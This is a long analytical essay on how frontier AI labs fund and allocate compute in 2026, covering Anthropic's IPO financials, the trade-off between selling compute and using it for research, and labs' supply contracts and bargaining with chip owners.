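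User data therefore looks like one of the easier outside inputs to give up, at least for progress in AI research. Agents don't learn from automatic checks which research questions are worth asking, and the agents in the NeurIPS test judged this badly. They can't learn it from ordinary customers either, so the lab would have to get this judgment from its own researchers or from experts it pays.

Some evidence suggests that practice on checkable problems helps with other subjects. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out errors in solutions to mathematics problems. Training on these conversations also raised the small Llama model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, from 26.3 to 33.1, and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, from 44.9 to 50.1. But both tests consist of questions with known answers, so the result is weak evidence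 about skills such as managing a project. The simulated users knew where the errors were only because human annotators had marked them.

Rubrics extend the method to some office work. A model can use one to check whether a financial report includes the right figures and follows from the data, but not whether the report changed a client's mind. If the same model writes the task and the rubric, the rubric may not cover mistakes the model can't detect.

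In the natural sciences, experiments can replace customers as the source of feedback, though they are slow and need equipment. Anthropic has set up its own life sciences laboratory. Reed suggests that an AI lab could also build factories where workers wear cameras and motion sensors. This would provide real-world data without AI customers, but it would be slow and very expensive.

To get training data on selling, managing and negotiating, a lab needs outsiders whose decisions it doesn't control. Reed thinks labs may get this experience by taking over industries one at a time and running the businesses themselves. They could then keep their best models private, but they would still depend on customers, who would be buying ordinary goods and services instead of AI.

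## Customers' money, and the choice between selling compute and using it for research

A lab that no longer needed recruits or user data would still have to pay for chips. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, so outsiders can now see in some detail how one frontier lab gets its money and how much of it goes to compute.

### How money becomes chips

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's run rate, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $80 billion at the end of October. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025.

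These sales now cover the compute Anthropic uses. In the first nine months of 2026 the company took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans to Anthropic that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

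Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion.

OpenAI was in a very different position in 2025. Its accounts for that year, made public through press reports, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Customers therefore covered less than 40% of its costs. Its sales have grown quickly since then, but it is uncertain by how much. A Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* put annualised revenue at $50 billion in October 2026, whereas Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion a month earlier.

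Anthropic raised another $107.3 billion in November, $81.3 billion of it from the public and $26 billion from a group of companies that included Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent, Alphabet. Even if customers already covered its costs, it needed investors because a lab has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace.

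Anthropic's customers have promised it far less in return. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and that many customers can reduce their spending whenever they like. Investors' money lets the company sign chip contracts in the expectation that customers will later pay for the chips.

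Investors also watch sales closely. In early October prospective buyers of the shares thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and a fall in technology shares in November lowered it further. Revenue had grown by almost half in a quarter, but it had more than doubled in the quarter before. A lab that announced an end to sales would give investors a much stronger reason to lower their valuation.

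Lenders would probably react similarly. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he hopes the company will earn an investment-grade credit rating and be able to borrow. Such a rating would be hard to get without regular income.

### How long a lab could stop selling

According to its accounts, Anthropic held about $132 billion at the end of September. The November share sales totaled $107 billion but probably added less than that to the company's funds, because banks charge fees and the draft prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

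If Anthropic had stopped selling to customers on 1 October 2026 and paid only what its contracts require, it would have paid $69.8 billion in the first year and an average of about $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Its money would have run out in early 2029, about two and a half years after it stopped selling. Without the November share sales, the money would have lasted about 18 months. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods, and cancelling contracts that allow cancellation would lengthen them.

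A lab that stopped selling compute and used it all for research would get a single increase in research compute and lose the revenue that helps fund much larger ones. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Taking every chip away from customers, including those who use Claude free of charge, would have increased compute for these purposes by at most about half. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than four times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

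It might still accept this if it expected to reach a decisive result before the money ran out. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, would fall within Anthropic's two and a half years. The reserves could seem sufficient to someone who trusted such dates and thought an automated researcher would quickly make more chips unnecessary or attract government money, but not to someone who expected the work to take five years.

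Labs that have raised money without a product partly test whether investors would pay for research alone. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. By the spring of 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion with nothing on sale. Anthropic began in 2021 with $124 million for research. Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google DeepMind researchers launched in late 2025, has raised $335 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. One of its founders, Anna Goldie, says the company has about as much compute as Google offered her to stay.

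Some investors will clearly pay for research well before there are sales, but the amounts are small for a frontier lab. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, $335 million would last about three days and $3 billion about four weeks. These companies also never had customers to lose. Their investors paid for the chance of a future business, so their willingness is weak evidence of how investors would treat a lab that closed an existing business.

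The more a lab earns from customers, the more it gives up if it stops selling to them. In 2025 investors were already paying most of OpenAI's costs, and without revenue they would have had to provide at most $13 billion more. Anthropic would now have to replace several times that amount each year.

### Weighing research against sales: an invented example

Labs usually have to decide whether to move some chips from customers to research, and few would stop selling altogether. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision to move chips depends on.

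A lab expects to have 200 units of compute next year. It considers moving 10 units from customers to research this year. Those 10 units would have earned enough revenue to buy 25 units next year, so if it moves them, it will have only 175. To end up with as much effective compute as before, it needs better algorithms to make up the difference:

200 ÷ 175 ≈ 1.143

The extra research must therefore raise algorithmic efficiency by more than 14% over what the lab would have achieved anyway, or the lab will be worse off next year than if it had served its customers.

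Investors can change the result in either direction.

| What investors do when sales fall | Compute next year | Extra efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace none of the lost revenue | 175 | 14% |
| Replace enough to buy 15 units | 190 | 5% |
| Replace all of it | 200 | none |
| Withdraw enough to buy another 25 units | 150 | 33% |

The second and third rows apply only if investors provide the money because the lab has moved its chips to research. If they would have given the same money anyway, the lab could have had both the money and the sales. With 25 extra units from investors in either case, it would have 225 units if it kept selling and 200 if it didn't, so the research would have to add 12.5% to make up the difference. Large reserves let a lab give up sales, but they hardly change how much it loses by doing so.

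Whether 10 units could produce a 14% gain depends on how strongly research responds to compute. Suppose the lab was already using 50 units for experiments, so the transfer adds 20%, and its efficiency would otherwise triple over the year. In the formula for labour and experiments, with equal weights, research speeds up by about 10% if there are few agents. Efficiency then ends the year 11% higher than it would have been, which is less than the 14% needed to justify the transfer. With 900 times the labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, research speeds up by about 16% and efficiency ends the year 19% higher, which is enough to justify it.

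Automation can give a lab a reason to move chips from customers to research even when it wants the revenue, because abundant agents make each additional experiment more valuable. The effect is larger if automation also raises the underlying pace of research. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, moving the chips would be worthwhile even with few agents.

But better models also earn more from customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue. After partner fees and marketing, about $5.50 of revenue remained for each dollar spent on serving. If the lab in the example earned at that rate, moving 10 units would leave it with 55 fewer units next year instead of 25 fewer, and the research would have to raise efficiency by 38%. Even with abundant agents, this would require efficiency to already be growing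 nearly eightfold a year. Some estimates for the whole process of making a model are that high, but the usual estimate is threefold a year.

Anthropic's $5.50 is an average, and the least profitable customers bring in less. The figure also depends on the lab being able to buy next year's chips at this year's prices, which may be optimistic. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of total compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third, and it blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. But it earned only $0.40 per dollar at the start of 2025, so withholding a chip from customers now costs Anthropic much more than it did then.

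The example also covers only one year. A better algorithm remains useful in later years and makes serving customers cheaper, which strengthens the case for research. But rivals may copy the algorithm, and customers who leave during a shortage may not return.

### How labs divide their chips now

Tom's Hardware's estimates from the prospectus show how Anthropic's choices have changed within a year.

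| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

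The share of Anthropic's compute going to paying customers fell from 44% to 27% while revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded the compute it had available. It still kept chips on research that a company trying only to maximise this year's profit would have moved to customers, where chips were earning several times their cost.

Anthropic could afford to choose research over sales because each chip that served customers earned so much. Revenue paid for both research and serving, and Anthropic came to depend more on customers for money even as the share of its chips serving them fell. A low share for customers is therefore not evidence that a lab could manage without them. OpenAI divided its compute spending in roughly the same way in 2024, when it relied much more on investors.

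Anthropic's accounts do not separate spending on training runs from spending on experiments or on the agents that help its researchers. The company has given one indication of how much it uses these agents. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. In April 2026 this value exceeded the month's personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, and between January and September it rose more than 250-fold.

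List prices greatly overstate what the agents cost Anthropic to run, since serving customers costs it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. But list price is the better measure for choosing between research and sales, because when customers want more compute than a lab can supply, every hour a chip spends on the lab's own agents is an hour the lab could have sold. At list price, Anthropic now gives up more revenue to run its agents than it pays its staff in cash. Part of the 250-fold rise may come from staff switching to more expensive models, since Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5.

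OpenAI's hundredfold rise over six months was in a different quantity, the share of its research compute that went to internal coding inference. Neither company has published the level it started from. A hundredfold rise could have taken the share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%, and only the second would have taken a noticeable number of chips from other uses.

A lab with a rich parent still faces this choice. Google's AI researchers share the company's own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), with its search business and its cloud customers. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg, in an article that the Los Angeles Times republished, that all three compete for every TPU. Google had yet to fulfil more than $460 billion in cloud contracts, and some current and former employees said researchers sometimes felt they were losing compute to customers.

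In 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, noticed that the company's Gemini model couldn't tell who was winning a board game from photographs of the board. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, so he left and founded Elorian to work on it. Much of his difficulty came from having to compete with other research for compute. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some projects for about three months, and researchers who want chips now tend to choose questions whose answers could be used in the next version of Gemini. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company's leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build the best models. Both his statement and the researchers' complaints could be true if Google reserves compute for its main models and lets customers compete with other research for the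 rest.

These accounts come mostly from people who left, several of whom now run startups and want to recruit. Still, they suggest that even a lab with unlimited money would have to weigh speculative research against selling compute if its chips were limited. Google doesn't need cloud revenue to pay its researchers, but it loses revenue whenever it turns cloud customers away.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The restriction gave a rare view of chips moving from one use to another. In the following week, across the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI examined, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the decline, so the total hardly changed. These percentages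 imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in those workloads.

When safety rules freed the chips, OpenAI used most of them for research on other models, so few can have gone to customers. A week is a short time, though, and moving chips to customers may take longer than moving them between experiments. Still, OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which fits the view that compute, rather than ideas, was limiting their research.

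All these figures come from companies that chose what to publish and how to count it. Dean and Larsen propose replacing them with a regular report, perhaps every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. In their example, a lab uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable, including 2% for customer work that later feeds into training. Another 19% serves customers, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring, other research and idle chips. These shares are illustrative and do not describe any company, so their resemblance to Anthropic's does not confirm either set of figures.

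Dean and Larsen want to use the reports to slow AI development. In their second example, also illustrative, a lab that has agreed to slow down cuts capability research to 20% of its compute and gives 51% to customers. Such a lab would earn more and improve its models more slowly, the reverse of what the strong form of the claim predicts. The main difficulty is classification, since a company could describe capability research as something else or run it on chips that it leaves out of the report. Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

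### Models that labs use before they sell them

A lab can also favour its own research by keeping a new model to itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos for about four months. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September. Within days of the release, it announced that an internal model, which it described as significantly more capable than Astra, had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI therefore already had a better model by the time customers could use Astra.

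Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that it had made his colleagues so productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes the post and argues that the leading labs are for a time "living in the future".

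Sottiaux had an obvious interest in praising a product his company had just put on sale, and no one has checked his six-month figure. He was also talking about OpenAI launching products earlier, so his remark is better evidence that an unreleased model helps a lab win customers than that it helps a lab do without them. Anthropic made the same connection in its prospectus, telling investors that compute for internal use "compounds these gains" and strengthens the company's leading position. Zvi reads this loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

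Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that how a lab should make money from its models depends on its lead over rivals. A lab with a long lead can sell access at a high price. A lab that is level with several others can't charge much for access and has to earn its money from products built on its models. A lab with a narrow lead may do best by withholding its strongest model and using it to build products that rivals with older models can't match. The article places OpenAI and Anthropic in this last situation.

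The article's argument is about what a lab sells, and the lab it describes would still need customers. The article acknowledges that this lab would also lose a great deal of revenue at first. Usage-based charges, including those for developers' access to the models, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Companies that build on a lab's models may also leave once the lab competes with them. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

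Sam Altman rejected the idea of OpenAI keeping its best models to itself. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power through AI "terrifying". OpenAI later released Astra, which is consistent with his statement but also with a purely commercial decision by a company that needed revenue. His promise would face a harder test if OpenAI could earn more by keeping a model than by selling it.

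Selling an older model while using the best one internally would lose a lab less revenue than ending sales, but how much less depends on competitors. Many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. According to Zvi, users disliked several of its models during that period and were impressed by Astra. Price cuts and seasonal effects may also have contributed to the slowdown. A lab that sold only an older model would risk a similar slowdown whenever a rival sold a better one.

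Labs also delay models for safety reasons, and such delays are not evidence that they are trying to do without customers. One way to tell the motives apart is to look at how the lab uses the model internally. A lab that withholds a model for commercial advantage will use it internally as much as it can. A lab worried about what the model might do will restrict its own staff too, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, even though this hindered its research on that model. Anthropic's prospectus describes an even clearer case, in which the company delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns and so could neither use that model nor sell it in the meantime.

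A lab can also sell a model in more than one form. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These restrictions suggest concern about misuse, since a lab trying to keep the model's abilities from competitors would have little reason to sell Fable to everyone.

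A lab's motives are harder to separate when it considers a model safe enough for its own staff but not for the public. It may sincerely delay the release for safety and still gain a private advantage. The delay can also create a danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic's warning that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its safety work. A chip shortage is another possible reason for delay, because a lab that can't serve its existing customers has little reason to rush out a model that is more expensive to run.

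Release dates alone are therefore poor evidence of a lab's intentions. Stronger evidence would be a lab that kept using a model freely after its safeguards were ready, and released it only when a competitor caught up. The records that Dean and Larsen propose list the model used for each internal and external job, so an auditor could see how long a lab had been using a model before customers got it, and how many chips the lab had given it in the meantime.

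## Who owns the chips, and who gains when they become the scarce input

OpenAI and Anthropic decide how to divide the chips they use between research and customers, but they rent nearly all of them, often from companies that also build AI models. If automated research makes chips the scarcest thing a lab needs, the owners might raise the rent or keep the chips for their own models.

### Owning, renting and using compute

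A company can own the chips it uses for research, training and running its models, or rent time on another company's chips under a contract that may run for ten years. The amount of compute it owns can differ greatly from the amount it uses. At the end of 2025, Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about a third of that.

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American labs were using at that time. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated calculations per second with an H100's.

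| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, which owned 4.98 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, which owned 2.31 million |
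| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and its share was close to 15%.

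The five labs together used about 6 million chips, probably less than half of the total. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Frontier labs can therefore still get more chips by outbidding other users, although long contracts tie up many of them.

The OpenAI figure is fairly solid because the company published the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power each chip model draws. It assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, allowing for installation time. As a separate check, OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at typical rental prices, close to the 1.74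 million from the power figures.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips.

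The main uncertainty for Google and Meta is how each divides its chips internally. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half. Google is probably the world's largest owner of AI compute, but DeepMind may have had less compute available than OpenAI rented.

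A lab doesn't always control the compute that runs its models. Cloud companies sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and serving Claude there took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not be able to move them to research.

These estimates predate two large deals. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It later agreed to rent a similar amount of computing capacity, starting in October, to Google, which itself rents capacity to Anthropic.

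### What the supply contracts fix

Anthropic's share prospectus gives the clearest public view of a lab's supply contracts. The company's compute commitments had risen slightly to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that it expects to incur about half of this, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

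Tom's Hardware lists the main contracts. The table uses a later, higher minimum for Google from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
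| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | On a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On a serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
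| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On a serious breach or missed delivery, and for most of it if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First deliveries in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the chips idle, but only as they deliver the capacity. About 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in an earlier draft of its IPO filing either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

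OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about its contracts. It reportedly rents mostly on long terms, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical. The cloud company CoreWeave has disclosed that it signed contracts worth $22 billion with OpenAI in 2025.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion, holds roughly 9% of the company, and has promised up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) also names Broadcom and Microsoft among the partners in November's private share sale.

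Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic give them little formal power. Zvi notes that their shares carry no votes, while Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But a supplier that owns part of a lab profits when the lab grows, so it has a reason to keep the lab supplied.

Anthropic buys computing power from more than one supplier. In April it called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", yet it has promised Google more money than Amazon, over a shorter period. OpenAI, which already bought from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, has also added Google and Amazon.

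Many of the companies that rent chips to AI labs also compete with them. Google and SpaceXAI train frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have large models of their own. Anthropic tells investors that the big cloud companies are "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". These companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and customers who bought Claude through them supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by promoting its own models to those customers, without restricting Anthropic's access to chips.

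### What a supplier could do when a contract ends

While a contract for specific capacity lasts, the supplier can't simply give the chips to a higher bidder. When the contract is ending, the supplier can raise the rent, offer the chips to someone else or give them to its own lab. It could also ask for other terms, such as more shares or a larger fee on the models it resells.

The published minimums specify how much Anthropic must spend but not how many chips the money will buy. If a contract lets the supplier change its prices, a $110 billion minimum protects the supplier's income much better than it protects the lab's research.

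Anthropic's first Broadcom leases end around 2031, its Microsoft and Google contracts in 2033 and its Amazon contract in 2036. Anthropic therefore won't have to negotiate renewals for most of its supply until after the dates by which OpenAI and others hope to automate AI research.

SpaceXAI is the large exception. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original agreement in May, at $1.25 billion a month. The companies have since expanded it, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft will then cost about $103 billion a year in total. More than a third of that will go to a direct competitor that could take back its chips around the middle of 2027.

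SpaceX would lose a great deal of income by ending the deal. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it described the deal as a way to support its own models while renting selected capacity to others. The short notice period also helps Anthropic, which could leave if it found cheaper chips elsewhere. But if chips are still scarce in 2027, SpaceX will find another tenant much more easily than Anthropic will replace the capacity.

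Rivalry may already be limiting what labs can buy. In October, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cited reports that, according to a leaked draft of the prospectus, Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. They have not refused to supply it, since it has promised them at least $276 billion. Everyone else was short of chips too, so it is hard to tell how much rivalry contributed.

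### An invented bargaining example

The numbers in this example are invented. A cluster of chips earns 100 a year, before rent, when it runs the leading lab's model, and 80 when it runs the next-best lab's model. Its owner pays 40 a year to operate it.

Suppose every cluster is rented and both labs want this one. The second lab would pay up to 80 and the leader up to 100, so to get the cluster the leader has to pay the owner at least 80, which leaves the leader a gain of at most 20.

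Now suppose that many clusters stand idle and one lab leads. An owner who turns the lab away earns nothing, so any rent above 40 is worth accepting. Owners undercut each other until the rent is about 40, and the leading lab keeps 60. The second lab can't push up the price, because it can take another idle cluster.

Automated research could change what a cluster earns with each lab's model. The table shows several possibilities.

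| Situation | Rent | Owner keeps after running costs | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce, models earn 100 and 80 | 80–100 | 40–60 | 0–20 |
| Chips idle, models earn 100 and 80 | about 40 | about 0 | about 60 |
| Chips scarce, both models earn twice as much | 160–200 | 120–160 | 0–40 |
| Chips scarce, only the leader improves, to 150 | 80–150 | 40–110 | 0–70 |
| Chips scarce, the second lab catches up to 95 | 95–100 | 55–60 | 0–5 |
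| Chips scarce, leader has an old lease at 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

If automation helps both labs equally, the chip owner's minimum profit triples from 40 to 120, although the owner did none of the research. If automation helps only the leader, the leader can keep much more, but the owner can bargain for part of the gain. How much the leader can keep depends much more on how far its model is ahead of the next bidder's than on how good its model is in absolute terms.

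An old lease protects the leader from higher chip rents until it expires. In the last row of the table, the leader pays 50 for chips that another lab would pay 80 to rent.

The example leaves out the cost of building clusters. Nobody would build one for a rent of 40, which only covers running costs, so a surplus of chips would eventually disappear if demand kept growing. High rents encourage companies to build, although new chip factories take years.

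### Which case 2026 resembles

Most of the evidence suggests that chips are scarce. The rental price of a given chip usually falls as newer chips arrive. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and just over $2 during 2024. But by May 2026 Epoch AI was reporting tight supply and a rise of about 30% in rental prices that year. It considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

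SpaceX's contract with Google suggests that some buyers pay far more. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI assumes are from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation and equal to about 280,000 H100s. That is roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. A survey in August 2025 put three-year rentals at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, so the comparison probably exaggerates the rise in the market price. Still, Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, and it would be unlikely to pay this much if it could easily get more elsewhere.

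SpaceX had spare chips, and told investors that the Anthropic deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This didn't make chips cheap for everyone, because other labs were eager to rent the spare ones. SpaceX could profit from a rival's success by renting it chips that would otherwise sit idle.

The leading labs have nevertheless kept more of their revenue than the example of scarce chips would suggest. Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the leading lab in the example would spend at least 80% when bidding for chips. The comparison is rough, since much of Anthropic's compute goes to research that doesn't yet earn anything.

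The likely reason is that Anthropic contracts for most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in 2026 it was still using chips at prices agreed before demand surged. It paid more for short-term capacity, which lowered its revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter. If the shortage lasts and newer contracts replace the old ones, we expect chip owners to take a larger share.

Chips could become still scarcer if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. By then, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip makers increased production. To maintain fourfold growth, the world's yearly spending on AI data centres, already near $1 trillion, would have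 to more than double each year.

The shortage could also turn into a surplus if customers bought less than the labs expected. Many clusters would then stand idle, and rents would fall. Long contracts protect a lab from rising rents, but they would also keep it from benefiting much from lower ones, because it would still owe the chips' owners its minimum payments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed.

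### How a lab that rents can protect itself

A lab can buy from several suppliers so that no single one can stop its research. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google chips, which lets it move work when one supplier becomes too expensive or runs short. But this doesn't help much when none of them has spare capacity.

Anthropic's several suppliers are also less independent of one another than they seem. Slightly more than half the value of the contracts in its prospectus, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for delivery from 2028 to 2031, is for Google's TPUs. Broadcom leases Anthropic some of these chips directly, so Google can't take them back to run Gemini. But Anthropic would still depend on Google's designs when replacing them.

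Equipment leases such as Broadcom's bring a lab closer to ownership, because the lab controls particular machines for five years instead of buying a service from a cloud company. The lab also needs somewhere to put the machines. Anthropic is leasing its own data centres and working with other operators, according to RTTNews.

A lab could also design its own chips. OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom and has agreed to use chips from AMD and Amazon, though Epoch AI assumes that none of these had reached a significant scale in 2025. Its own design would make a lab less dependent on Nvidia, but the lab would still need a manufacturer. If the factories are full, it has to compete with its own chip suppliers for space in them.

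Owning chips can be much cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips cost the company less than $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, which is less than half the cost of renting comparable Nvidia chips. Google uses its own designs and pays no profit to a cloud company. A lab that bought its own chips would save part of that difference, but it would also bear the loss if the chips became obsolete or demand fell.

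A lab that is short of chips cannot fix the shortage quickly with money alone. Anthropic could afford many chips from its reserves, but it would have to order them before it knew how good its automated researchers would be. If a lab waits until its agents can use the chips productively, others may have already reserved them.

### Firms that own both models and chips

A company that owns chips and trains models can profit whichever lab leads. If Google's own model would earn 80 from the cluster in the example, Google can use the cluster itself or rent it to the leader for more than 80, so it doesn't need a second bidder to push up the price. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it gets part of whatever Anthropic keeps.

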